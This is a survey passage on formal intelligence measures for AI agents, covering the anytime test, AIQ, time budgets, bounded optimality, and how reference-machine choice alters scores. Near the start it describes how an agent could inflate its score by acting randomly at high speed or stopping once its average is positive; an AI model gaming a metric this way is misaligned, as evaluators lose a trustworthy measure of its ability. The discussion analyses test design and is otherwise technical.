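Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also object that Υ ignores the agent's speed, which is separate from the environment's computing time. They argue that if time does not matter, building an intelligent system looks easier than it is, because an exhaustive search might be good enough.

Adding a time limit gives agents new ways to inflate their scores. If the score is the total reward collected in a minute, an agent that is only slightly better than random can score highly by acting extremely fast. If the score is the average reward per action, an agent can act at random until its average happens to be positive and then stop.

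Their solution is to ignore the latest rewards if the agent stops acting. The number of rewards that count is

completed actions × (time of the last action / total time)

rounded down, starting with the earliest reward. Suppose an agent acts once a second, receives −1, 1 and 1, and then stops with an average of 0.33. After six seconds only 3 × 3/6 = 1.5 rewards count, which rounds down to one, so its score is −1. If it never acts again, its score eventually becomes 0.

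### How the anytime test adapts

The test assumes nothing about the agent's ability or speed. It begins with an environment of complexity 1 and a time slot of one microsecond. After each environment, it makes the next slot 50% longer and multiplies the complexity by 1 + R/2, where R is the agent's average reward. An agent that averages 0.5 at complexity 8 moves up to complexity 10, and one that averages −0.5 moves down to 6. No environment appears twice, and the final score is the average of R over all environments.

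The change in complexity depends on the size of R, which prevents another kind of cheating. If any negative result brought easier environments, an agent could alternate between excellent scores and very slightly negative ones and never face a difficult environment. Under the actual rule, an agent can return to much easier environments only by getting large negative rewards, which lower its final score.

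A slow agent scores 0 in every environment whose time slot is too short for it to act. An agent that needs a second per action scores 0 in the first 35 environments, and one that needs a millisecond scores 0 in the first 18. Being a thousand times slower therefore means scoring 0 in 17 more environments, and each further slowdown by a factor of 1.5 adds about one more. The penalty is roughly logarithmic, like the penalty for running time in Levin complexity.

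Even when the slots are long enough for a slow agent to act, it gets fewer observations in each one and has less opportunity to learn. Slowness doesn't lower the score any further for an agent that has nothing to learn, because the score is an average per action.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that speed matters less the longer the test lasts. But the time slots grow exponentially, so this happens very slowly. The first 50 environments take about 21 minutes, and the first 100 would take about 26,000 years. Scores also depend on the length of the first slot, for which they mention the Planck time, about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, as the smallest possible value. If the first slot were that short, an agent that needs a second per action would score 0 in the first 245 environments.

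They also define a version that counts actions instead of seconds. It gives the same score to two agents that behave identically, even if one is much slower, though the slower one takes longer to test.

### Twenty people and a learning program

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, in *Comparing humans and AI agents*. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action will lead to in each situation, and updates it after every action.

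Each participant played seven games on networks of three to nine cells. Two figures, Good and Evil, moved around the network in a fixed, repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. Participants could see the whole network but had to work out which figure was which. They had 20 moves on the smallest network and 80 on the largest, for a total of 350 across the seven games. People saw colored squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull and crossbones would have revealed which figure was Evil.

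| | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |

The difference between people and Q-learning was not statistically significant (P = 0.51). Both did worse when the movement patterns were more complex, and the correlation between complexity and performance was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

With only 20 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. The conditions also favored Q-learning, because Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had chosen its settings from 400 combinations to suit this kind of environment. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that the test had failed to capture the real difference between it and a person.

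A companion trial, *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (2011), compared Q-learning with other programs. In one example with eight cells and 10,000 moves, a random agent averaged about 0, and an agent that followed Good whenever Good was next to it averaged just under 0.5. Q-learning reached about 0.63, and an agent that could foresee Good's next move reached 0.83. Q-learning took a long time to overtake the follower, so 80 moves were probably far too few for it to reach its best score.

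Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, suggest several reasons why people did no better than Q-learning. The environments were simple enough for Q-learning to store much of what it needed in its table. The agents Good and Evil did not react to the player, so social skills were useless. The games were unrelated, so people could not apply what they had learned in one game to the next.

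The trial did not measure speed or adapt its difficulty, so it tested neither of the features that made the anytime test new. The researchers expected people to take about four seconds per move. Under the original clock, which started at a microsecond, someone that slow would have scored 0 in the first 38 environments, and the comparison would have favored the program much more.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

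Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to Υ. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) is an agent's average reward over a large random sample of programs, each serving as an environment.

The reference machine runs BF, a programming language with only eight instructions. One adds 1 to a memory cell, and another moves to the next cell. Legg and Veness added a ninth that writes a random symbol, so that environments can include chance. In each round, the program reads the agent's latest actions and outputs an observation and a reward, which is scaled to between −100 and 100.

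To draw an environment, AIQ generates random bits until they form a complete program. Short programs come up more often this way, so AIQ can average the results without calculating K. This avoids a lot of computation. The C-test's designers had to run more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a 15-symbol program. However, AIQ gives only the length of the program it drew, and a shorter one might produce the same environment.

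A random program may never finish its response, so AIQ discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round. About 90% of programs stay within this limit, and raising it made no measurable difference to the results. The test also runs each program twice, once with all its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected AIQ of 0.

Short programs still don't dominate completely, as a substantial share of a sample of 200,000 valid environments had 20 or more symbols. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols not very interesting and could not understand many of those with 30.

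They tested six agents, and the order after 100,000 rounds per environment was what they had expected, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually repeats the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Basic Q-learning |
| Q(λ) | Q-learning that also gives earlier actions credit for a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
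| MC-AIXI-CTW | Predicts the environment and plans ahead |

With fewer rounds, every learning agent scored lower. The order stayed the same except that MC-AIXI-CTW, which learned more slowly, lost its lead. AIQ therefore penalizes agents that need a lot of experience, as Υ does.

### MC-AIXI-CTW and the value of more search

MC-AIXI-CTW, the game-learning program that Hutter cited in 2012, approximates both parts of the AIXI equation. It predicts by replacing the mixture of all programs with *context tree weighting*, an efficient way to average over many models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. It plans by simulating a sample of possible futures, with more simulations for the actions that look promising.

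Its power depends on two settings, the context depth, which is how many recent bits its models can use, and the number of futures it simulates before each action. Legg and Veness varied both, with 50,000 rounds per environment. More simulations consistently raised its AIQ. Greater depth seemed to stop helping at about 8 bits, though the margin of error was too large to be sure.

AIQ measures only the improvement in reward from the additional simulations, even if running ten times as many takes ten times as long. The 1,000-step limit counts the environment's steps, and the environment does not advance while the agent computes. Computing time did limit the tests, because MC-AIXI-CTW was so much slower than the other agents that the testers could not run it on the full 10,000 sampled programs.

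### Games with a time budget

Schaul and colleagues wanted to limit the agent's computation as well. They list three existing ways to make AIXI more practical: use the speed prior, run a Gödel machine with a fixed amount of computation per action, or approximate AIXI by sampling, as MC-AIXI-CTW does. They note that Υ could also use the speed prior, as Legg and Hutter had suggested in 2006.

They consider two ways to penalize a slow agent. A test can weight performance by the resources used, as Goertzel does, or give every agent a limited budget. They call the first option seriously flawed because a "hyperactive" agent can act randomly at great speed and multiply a tiny reward by a huge number. Goertzel's ratio ranks Reflex first for much the same reason.

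They therefore give each agent a total time budget T for a game. The agent can practice for as much of that time as it chooses, then switches once to an evaluation phase. Its score is the average reward over the games it completes in that phase. A slow learner can spend most of the budget on practice, and an agent that only reasons can skip practice. Preferably, the game continues while the agent thinks and treats the agent as passing, which puts slow agents at a disadvantage in games where timing matters.

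The test draws games from a *game description language*, in which simple games have short descriptions. The length of a description depends heavily on the language. The rules of tic-tac-toe take two pages in one language and six lines in another. If a game has a fixed opponent, such as Deep Blue, the opponent's program length and computing time count towards the game's complexity.

In one version, half the games have the smallest budget T₀, a quarter have 2T₀, an eighth have 4T₀ and so on. An agent that needs 2ᵏ times the smallest budget to do anything can score in only about 2^(−k) of the games. Each doubling of the time it needs halves the highest score it can get, a much harsher penalty than in the anytime test. But an agent that already finishes within T₀ gains nothing from being faster unless it uses the extra time to learn or plan.

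### The three agents against the clock

In the three-agent example, suppose the machine runs a billion steps a second. Reflex then takes 10 nanoseconds per action, Learner a microsecond and Searcher a second. Suppose also that a game in the budget test needs only one action, and that each agent gets its average reward over E1, E2 and E3 whenever it has time to act. AIQ would discard E2, which takes 1,024 steps, and weight the other two by program length.

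| | AIQ | Anytime test, first 21 minutes | Budget test, T₀ = 10 steps | Budget test, T₀ = 1,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reflex | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Learner | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.005 | 0.67 |
| Searcher | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.000000007 | 0.000001 |

AIQ does not penalize slow thinking, so it ranks Searcher first. The anytime test does the same if it counts actions instead of seconds.

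With a clock, the anytime test ranks Learner first and Searcher last. Searcher would overtake Reflex after about 72 minutes and Learner after roughly 300,000 years. If the first slot lasted a second instead of a microsecond, all three could act from the beginning, and Searcher would lead from then on.

Limiting the budget removes the advantage of hyperactive agents, but the budget test's ranking depends just as much on the smallest budget chosen. Reflex ranks first if that budget is 10 steps, Learner if it is 1,000, and Searcher if it is a billion.

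Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest giving an unknown agent both versions of their test. If the agent does badly with the clock but well without it, the examiner can conclude that the agent is intelligent but slow. They also consider reporting intelligence and speed as separate numbers, which would describe Searcher better than any single column in the table.

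## Optimal agents on a fixed machine, 1995 to 2013

Schaul and colleagues made a time budget part of a test. In 1995, ten years before Legg and Hutter outlined Υ, Russell and Subramanian had already made limited computation part of the definition of a good agent in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They fix a machine and ask which program does best on it. Slowness counts against a program only if the delay affects its results.

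### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish an agent's function, which gives its action at every moment, from the program that produces the function. The environment keeps changing while the program runs, and the agent does nothing until the program selects an action. A slow program and a fast one that would select the same actions therefore produce different functions, whereas in Legg and Hutter's formula they would produce the same one.

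Let V(l, M) be the expected utility of running program l on machine M, averaged over a set of environments that the designer chooses. A program l is *bounded-optimal* for M if

V(l, M) ≥ V(l′, M) for every program l′ that M can run

A perfectly rational agent would maximize V over all functions, including those that no program on the machine M can produce in time. In tournament chess on a personal computer, a program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2^(67 million) different programs. At least one of these has the best expected result against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian do not know which one, but it exists, runs on the machine and would be worth having.

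The statistician I. J. Good had earlier proposed that an agent should choose the best amount of thinking for each decision. Working out that amount takes time, often more than the decision itself. Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem by comparing how whole programs perform across all the situations they will face. A bounded-optimal program may spend too long on a particular move, as long as no other program does better on average.

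Eric Horvitz had used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987. *Bounded optimality*, a list of his papers, includes a 1988 analysis of decisions with known and uncertain deadlines. Both kinds of deadline are also central to Russell and Subramanian's main example.

### A mail sorter with a deadline

A machine reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It must finish before the next letter arrives. The following numbers are adapted from a small example in the paper. The machine has three reading methods:

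- fast, which takes 2 seconds and is right 40% of the time
- medium, which takes 5 seconds and is right 60% of the time
- slow, which takes 7 seconds and is right 70% of the time.

A program is a sequence of methods. When time runs out, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate method it has completed. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1, and a letter without an answer is worth 0.

| Condition | Fast | Medium | Slow | Fast, then medium |
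|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deadline after 6 seconds | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| No deadline, each second costs 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Deadline at a random time from 0 to 10 seconds | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

With a known deadline or a fixed penalty per second, running a single method is always best. With a random deadline, getting a rough answer first can be better. The sequence in the last column has no answer for the first 2 seconds, the fast answer for the next 5 and the medium answer for the last 3, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38.

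Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter with 40 neural networks of different speeds. When letters arrived every 10 seconds on average, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

### Allowing a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is hard to prove for anything much more complicated than the mail sorter. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker version. A program l is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is a constant k such that

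V(l, kM, n) ≥ V(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and all sufficiently large n

Here kM is the same machine made k times faster, and V is now the lowest value across all environments of complexity n. They speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because deadlines stay the same even if a program needs longer.

This version lets one program handle any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. In the mail sorter, it uses no method for the 1-second deadline, the fast method for 2 and 4 seconds, and the slow method for 8 seconds. As in universal search, the doubling increases the time needed by at most a factor of 4, so a machine four times faster makes up for it.

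On the faster machine, this program scores 0.60 with the random deadline, above the 0.38 of the best sequence on the original machine. On the original machine it scores only 0.32, because it repeats the fast method and never finishes the slow one. An asymptotically optimal program can therefore score lower than another program on the same machine. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the property would be of little use if k were enormous.

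### An environment that computes the agent

Russell and Subramanian leave the choice of environments to the designer. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, combine Russell and Subramanian's approach with Legg and Hutter's weighting of all computable environments. They consider every program that takes at most t steps per round and fits, along with its working memory, into l bits. If a program has not produced an output after t steps, the machine performs a default action. The best agent is the program with the highest expected utility.

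Only finitely many programs fit into l bits, so one of them must have the highest value. A computer can run that program, but no general method can identify it, because the values depend on the incomputable mixture of environments. AIXItl is far too slow to meet the same limits.

The memory limit rules out the enormous lookup tables that could otherwise approach AIXI's score with little computation per round.

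This agent still runs on a computer outside its world, where nothing can damage the hardware or change the code. Orseau and Ring's main proposal removes that separation. The agent's program is part of the environment, and the environment computes it. If πₜ is the content of the agent's memory at time t, the value of a history is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum is over all possible contents πₜ. Here ρ gives the probability that the environment produces each of them, u is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ is the weight of time t. The designer chooses only the initial program π₁, which may have at most l bits. After that, the environment determines everything, including how much the agent can compute, so the formula needs no time limit.

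One of Orseau and Ring's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy it. A glider travels one cell diagonally every four steps. If one starts 100 cells away, the agent has about 400 steps to detect it and respond, so a better plan that takes 500 steps would come too late.

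AIXI cannot exist in such a world, because no program can carry out its calculation. AIXI, as Hutter defined it, also cannot predict that something might alter its code or that its actions might affect its own hardware. Approximations of AIXI can still compete, but they must act in time, like any other program.

The two machines from the start of this reference, which give identical responses but differ a billionfold in computation, could now get very different scores. The slower one would respond later, and its extra computation would change the environment. Even if they ran at equal speed, an environment could reward only one of them based on its code. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that gives it no reward and gives all other agents full reward, so no agent can match every other agent in every environment.

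The formula is an imperfect measure of intelligence because it also rewards toughness. A heart behind a solid wall could survive as long as the heart of an agent that cleverly dodges every glider. The boundary between agent and environment may also blur after the first step, making it unclear whose success the formula measures. Applying the formula requires a good model ρ of the actual universe, which Orseau and Ring say we greatly lack.

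An agent that predicts the effects of its own computation has to reason about itself. Orseau and Ring do not build a solution into their definition, because the best program will handle self-reference as well as is useful. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) discuss the same issue for agents that improve themselves in *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*.

### A price for information

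Instead of setting a limit, one can subtract a cost from the agent's expected utility. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, which appeared in its final form in 2013, propose such a rule. An agent begins with default probabilities p₀(x) for its possible choices x and changes them to p(x) in order to maximize

Σ p(x) × U(x) − (1/β) × Σ p(x) × log₂ [p(x) / p₀(x)]

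The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures, in bits, how far the agent has moved from its default behavior. The factor 1/β is the price of one bit. (Ortega and Braun use natural logarithms, so their β is in different units.) The best probabilities are proportional to

p₀(x) × 2^(β × U(x))

Suppose an agent faces 1,024 buttons. One gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. By default, the agent presses a button at random. Always pressing the right button takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

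| β | Price per bit | Probability of the right button | Expected reward minus cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.2 | 3% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.50 |

The agent keeps its default behavior as β approaches zero, because the penalty for using information becomes too large. As β grows without limit, the penalty disappears and the agent maximizes expected utility. Ortega and Braun use a negative β, which leads to the worst choices, to model an environment that works against the agent.

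The logarithm follows from assuming that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probabilities, that rarer outcomes cost more, and that the total is the same whether the agent narrows them down in one step or several. Going from 1,024 buttons to one must therefore cost as much as halving the number ten times. An earlier paper, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), bases the same trade-off on the physical cost of changing a system's state. Economists can read the logarithmic cost as a cost of acquiring information, as *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) does.

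Solving this optimization problem takes more calculation than simply maximizing utility, but Ortega and Braun argue that the agent need not know the formula. It can search at random until its resources run out, and an observer can then use the formula to describe its choices. They give the example of drawing numbered balls from an urn, putting each one back and keeping the highest number seen. More draws produce a higher number on average, but each further draw helps less. With numbers from 1 to 10 and a cost of 0.02 per draw, the best number of draws is about 35. The number of draws plays much the same role as β.

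Outside random search, however, bits of information can be a poor measure of how much computing an agent does. An agent that reads the number of the right button from a note needs only a few steps, while one that has to factor a huge integer to find the number could need years. Both agents move 10 bits away from the same default, so the rule assigns them the same cost. It also assigns the same cost to two machines that behave identically, even if one computes far more than the other. Ortega and Braun acknowledge that they have not yet related their costs to the time and memory that algorithms use.

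### The three agents on a budget

A fixed budget can also be combined with Υ in the three-agent example. An agent that needs more steps than the budget allows gets no reward, and any other agent keeps its usual score.

| Budget (steps) | Reflex | Learner | Searcher |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.141 | 0.275 | 0 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.141 | 0.275 | 0.406 |

Reflex ranks first at 100 steps, Learner at 10,000 and Searcher at 10 billion. Learner takes the lead at 1,000 steps and Searcher at a billion. The fourth agent, which needs 1,000 steps to earn 0.99 everywhere, would score 0.402 from that point on and stay ahead until Searcher had enough steps to finish.

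Each agent's intelligence is then a curve that gives its score at each step budget. Dividing Υ by steps ranked Reflex far above the other agents, even when 10 billion steps were available. On the curves, Reflex is the best choice only when the budget is too small for any better agent to finish.

Sunehag calls a curve of this kind a system's *grasp*. One system's grasp dominates another's if the first system can reach every level of performance that the second reaches, with no more work. This ordering is close to the partial ordering that Yudkowsky fell back on, and it does not rank systems whose curves cross. Sunehag also fixes how much information about the task each system receives, because a hint can replace a great deal of computation.

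The budget is harder to define when success depends on chance. Sunehag compares two systems that succeed in 10% and 40% of their attempts, using the same resources per attempt. For at least a 90% chance of success, the first needs a budget for 22 attempts and the second for 5.

In the mail sorter example, an agent can do well at almost every budget by running Reflex, then Learner, then Searcher, and using the best answer available when time runs out. It scores 0.141 with a budget of at least 10 steps, 0.275 from 1,010 steps and 0.406 from 1,000,001,010 steps. The best of the original three agents beats it only at budgets from 1,000 to 1,009 steps and in a narrow range just above a billion.

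A single score requires weights for the budgets. If budgets of 100, 10,000 and 10 billion steps are equally likely, the average scores are 0.141 for Reflex, 0.183 for Learner and 0.135 for Searcher. If the largest budget is nearly certain, Searcher has the highest average.

One can also plot the highest score any program reaches at each budget. That curve never falls, because a program that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. Genewein and colleagues expect Υ to rise smoothly with computation if the algorithms are ideal, although real systems may improve unevenly on particular tasks.

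### Is the machine an arbitrary choice?

If another computer had a special instruction that let Learner finish in 50 steps, Learner would rank first at a budget of 100, even though it would choose the same actions as before. The ranking therefore seems to measure the hardware as much as the agent.

Russell and Subramanian accept that their standard depends on the machine. They speculate that good designs will stay much the same over a fairly wide range of machines, except for very small ones, where a minor change can matter, and very powerful ones, where ignoring computing limits works well enough. They do not prove this. The asymptotic version of their standard does not depend on the machine because it ignores constant factors.

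Dependence on the machine is harmless for an engineer, because the program has to run on some particular machine anyway. It is more of a problem when the agents being compared cannot run on the same machine. A person's way of thinking cannot run on a laptop, so comparing a person with a program requires a common unit such as seconds. A faster processor can then raise the program's score even if the program is unchanged.

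Someone must also decide what belongs to the agent. Sunehag notes that a library of ready-made routines can count as part of a system or as an outside resource. Either way, the total must include the work of using the library.

Kurzweil's definition can favor a tiny machine that makes perfect use of its steps. To avoid this problem, the ranking has to use the value V that a program achieves, without extra credit for being the best program on its machine.

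### Finding the best program

The 40 networks in the mail sorter can form about 1.1 trillion sequences ordered from less to more accurate. Russell and Subramanian find the best sequence by building a table of partial results, which takes on the order of a million steps. This works because the program is only a list of methods with known speeds and accuracies. No similar shortcut exists for searching all programs that fit into 8 megabytes.

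Their main reply is that a designer can learn a program close to the best. Suppose each learned method comes within 0.02 of the best method with the same running time, and each estimate of a method's value is accurate to within 0.01. The resulting sequence of methods is at most 0.04 worse than the best one. But this guarantee covers only sequences drawn from a chosen class of methods, and a program of a different kind might do much better.

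However, a tester can rank agents without finding the best program. To compare Reflex with Learner, the tester needs only their rewards and running times. If an agent has to find its own program during the test, that search should also count toward its computing budget.

Psychologists can make the difficulty part of their model. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) represents people as searching for a short program that reproduces a sequence. A learner in the model can keep only programs of limited length, try a limited number of candidates and revise a limited number of earlier choices.

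## How the choice of reference machine changes the score, 2009 to 2015

Even with a fixed computing budget, an agent's score depends on how much weight each environment gets. In Υ, these weights come from program lengths on the reference machine. Work from 2009 to 2015 showed that if the machine is unrestricted, a suitable choice can give almost any agent a score near the top or the bottom of the range.

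### Why a constant difference can reverse a ranking

Switching from one universal machine to another changes an environment's complexity, K, by at most a constant number of bits, c, so its weight, 2^(−K), changes by at most a factor of 2^c. Each agent's score therefore also changes by at most a factor of 2^c, but the ranking of agents can change.

Suppose there are only two environments, Maze and Cards, and two agents, Walker and Player. Maze is simpler than Cards on machine U but more complex on machine U′.

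| | Maze | Cards | Υ on U | Υ on U′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| K on U (bits) | 2 | 5 | – | – |
| K on U′ (bits) | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| Walker's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| Player's expected reward | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.209 |

Walker scores more than twice as much as Player on U but less than half as much on U′, although the complexities differ by only 3 bits. With a constant of 3 bits, one agent's score can fall by a factor of 8 while the other's rises by a factor of 8, so an agent is certain to keep its lead only if it scores more than 64 times as much as the other. With a constant of 1,000 bits, the required factor is about 10⁶⁰².

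According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists usually treat the choice of machine as insignificant because they prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. "Walker has a higher Υ than Player" is not such a theorem.

The choice of reference machine affects predictors less than agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that when a predictor uses Solomonoff's prior on a computable sequence, switching machines changes the bound on its mistakes only by a constant, which matters less as the sequence gets longer. A predictor also sees the right answer after every guess, whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. A bad prior can therefore stop an agent from ever collecting the evidence that would correct the prior.

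In the three-agent example, no change of weights can alter the order, because Searcher earns more than Learner in all three environments and Learner earns more than Reflex. But Leike and Hutter prove that when all computable environments count, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. This is because, where two agents first act differently, some environment gives full reward forever for one agent's action and nothing for the other's.

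### Hibbard's biased machine

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard showed how far the weights can be pushed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009). Choose any environment, such as chess, and build a new reference machine from an old one as follows:

- The program "1" runs the chosen environment.
- A program that starts with between 1 and n zeros followed by a 1 never finishes.
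- A program that starts with n + 1 zeros runs the rest of its code on the old machine.

The new machine is still universal, because it can run every old program with n + 1 zeros in front. But the chosen environment now has a complexity of 1 bit and a weight of 1/2, while all the others have a combined weight of less than 2^(−n). With n = 10, an agent that earns 0.8 in the chosen environment scores between 0.4 and 0.401, however it performs in the others.

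If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue gets one of the highest scores possible instead of a very low one.

AIXI can lose in the same way. Hibbard (2008), in an extended version of the paper, describes an environment with a table of AIXI's first n actions. It gives AIXI no reward in those rounds and gives another agent full reward. If most of the reward comes early and the new machine gives this environment half the weight, the other agent can score higher than AIXI. AIXI is optimal only for the weights it uses to choose its actions, and those still come from the old machine. An AIXI defined on the new machine would have the highest score there.

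### A prior that keeps AIXI from exploring

Even an AIXI that uses the same machine as the test can behave badly. Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy π, such as "always press button A", and add an environment ν to AIXI's usual mixture ξ. As long as the agent follows π, ν responds exactly as ξ predicts. The first time the agent does anything else, ν stops all reward forever. The new mixture is

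ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so ξ′ is a legitimate universal mixture, and some universal machine produces it.

ν and ξ make identical predictions as long as AIXI follows π, so no observation changes their relative probability. With ε = 0.01, AIXI therefore still assigns ν a probability of about 99%. Suppose it expects half of the available reward if it continues to press A. Pressing B brings nothing if ν is true and at most the full reward otherwise, so the expected reward from B is less than 0.01 of the available reward, and AIXI presses A.

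In the earlier example with two buttons, AIXI tried button B with ten rounds left. Under the new mixture it never tries B, so it never learns whether B gives more reward. Leike and Hutter call this mixture a *dogmatic prior*. AIXI abandons the policy only if it expects a future reward of ε or less from following it.

The policy π can do worse than random guessing. If it predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI copies it and earns a third of the reward, while random guesses would earn half. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids the problem in this task because the threat of losing later rewards cannot influence it.

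*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, reproduced the effect on a small grid. The agent started nearly certain that the squares next to it were traps. There were no traps, but the agent never gave up this belief and performed almost as badly as possible.

A second construction gives every agent the same score. Suppose the agent has two possible actions and only the first m rounds count. Every program on the machine begins with m extra bits, one for each round, which determine whether the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. All combinations of swaps are equally probable, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward, and all actions are equally good for AIXI. The shortest program on this machine has more than m bits, which is one reason Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural.

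More exploration would help. Leike and Hutter mention BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore that adds exploration to a Bayesian agent. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value approaches zero on any reference machine. However, it must take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can satisfy it by entering a trap, where none of its actions make any difference.

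### Scores near the maximum and the minimum

The dogmatic prior also determines which policies score well. AIXI has the highest score on its own machine. If that machine has a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI acts like π for all the rounds that noticeably affect the score, so π scores almost as high as AIXI. Leike and Hutter conclude that every computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine.

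The maximum score may be low, because the dogmatic prior lowers the scores of other policies without giving π any extra reward. To give π a high score, one can add an environment that gives full reward forever if the agent's first action matches π's, and no reward otherwise.

The reverse of this environment produces low scores. Leike and Hutter take an AIXI defined on one machine and build an environment that gives no reward if the agent's first action matches AIXI's, and full reward otherwise. If the reference machine puts 99% of the weight on this environment, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The same method gives a low score to any computable policy with a fixed first action.

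### What unlimited computation is worth

On a machine with a dogmatic prior for "do nothing", a one-line program comes as close to AIXI's score as an enormous lookup table does on an ordinary machine. AIXI's unlimited computation raises the score by less than ε on that machine, but might raise it substantially on another. The value of the extra computation therefore depends partly on the machine.

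The three-agent example can include such a case. Suppose a fourth environment, E4, gives full reward if the agent's first action is the same as Reflex's and no reward otherwise. Learner and Searcher both start with other actions. On the old machine, E4 has a long program, so it has very little weight in the score. On a new machine, the program "1" runs E4 in 4 steps, and every old program needs a single 0 in front.

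| | Υ, old machine | Υ, new machine | Score with weights 2^(−Kt), new machine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reflex | 0.141 | 0.570 | 0.142 |
| Learner | 0.275 | 0.138 | 0.027 |
| Searcher | 0.406 | 0.203 | 0.033 |

Reflex, the agent that uses the least computation, now ranks first by Υ, which does not penalize computation. It also ranks first with time-penalized weights, because E4's program is fast as well as short.

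A time penalty offers some protection, because an environment that enforces π has to calculate what π would do. The penalty greatly reduces that environment's weight if π is slow to compute, but only slightly if π is fast. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the dogmatic construction more flexible by pairing each environment with a twin that has a much higher weight. The twin behaves identically while the agent follows π and stops all reward once the agent deviates. If π is fast to compute, the twin of a fast environment should also be fast, so restricting the test to fast environments would not exclude the twins.

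Dividing Υ by the number of computing steps does not solve the problem either. Suppose the program "1" runs an environment that rewards only Searcher's first action, and every old program needs 25 zeros in front. Searcher's Υ per step is then 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ and Reflex's is 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Searcher ranks first even though it uses 100 million times as many steps.

### Restricting the machine

Legg and Hutter had suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for example by capping its number of states and symbols. This would exclude a machine with a long table of AIXI's actions built in.

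A limit on the reference machine's complexity is less effective against simple policies. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run any ordinary program with only 7 extra bits. An interpreter that runs the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary machine needs roughly enough bits to describe the ordinary machine, the policy π and ε. "Do nothing" has a very short description, so the limit might well allow the machine that favors it. Leike and Hutter also consider requiring short interpreters in both directions, but object that someone would still have to choose the machine to compare against.

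They cite Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural machine without making such a choice. Müller imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with machines that are easy to simulate coming up more often. He looked for probabilities of reaching each machine that would stay the same from step to step, but none exist.

Averaging over all machines does not remove the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that any weighted average of the priors from all universal machines is itself the prior of some universal machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

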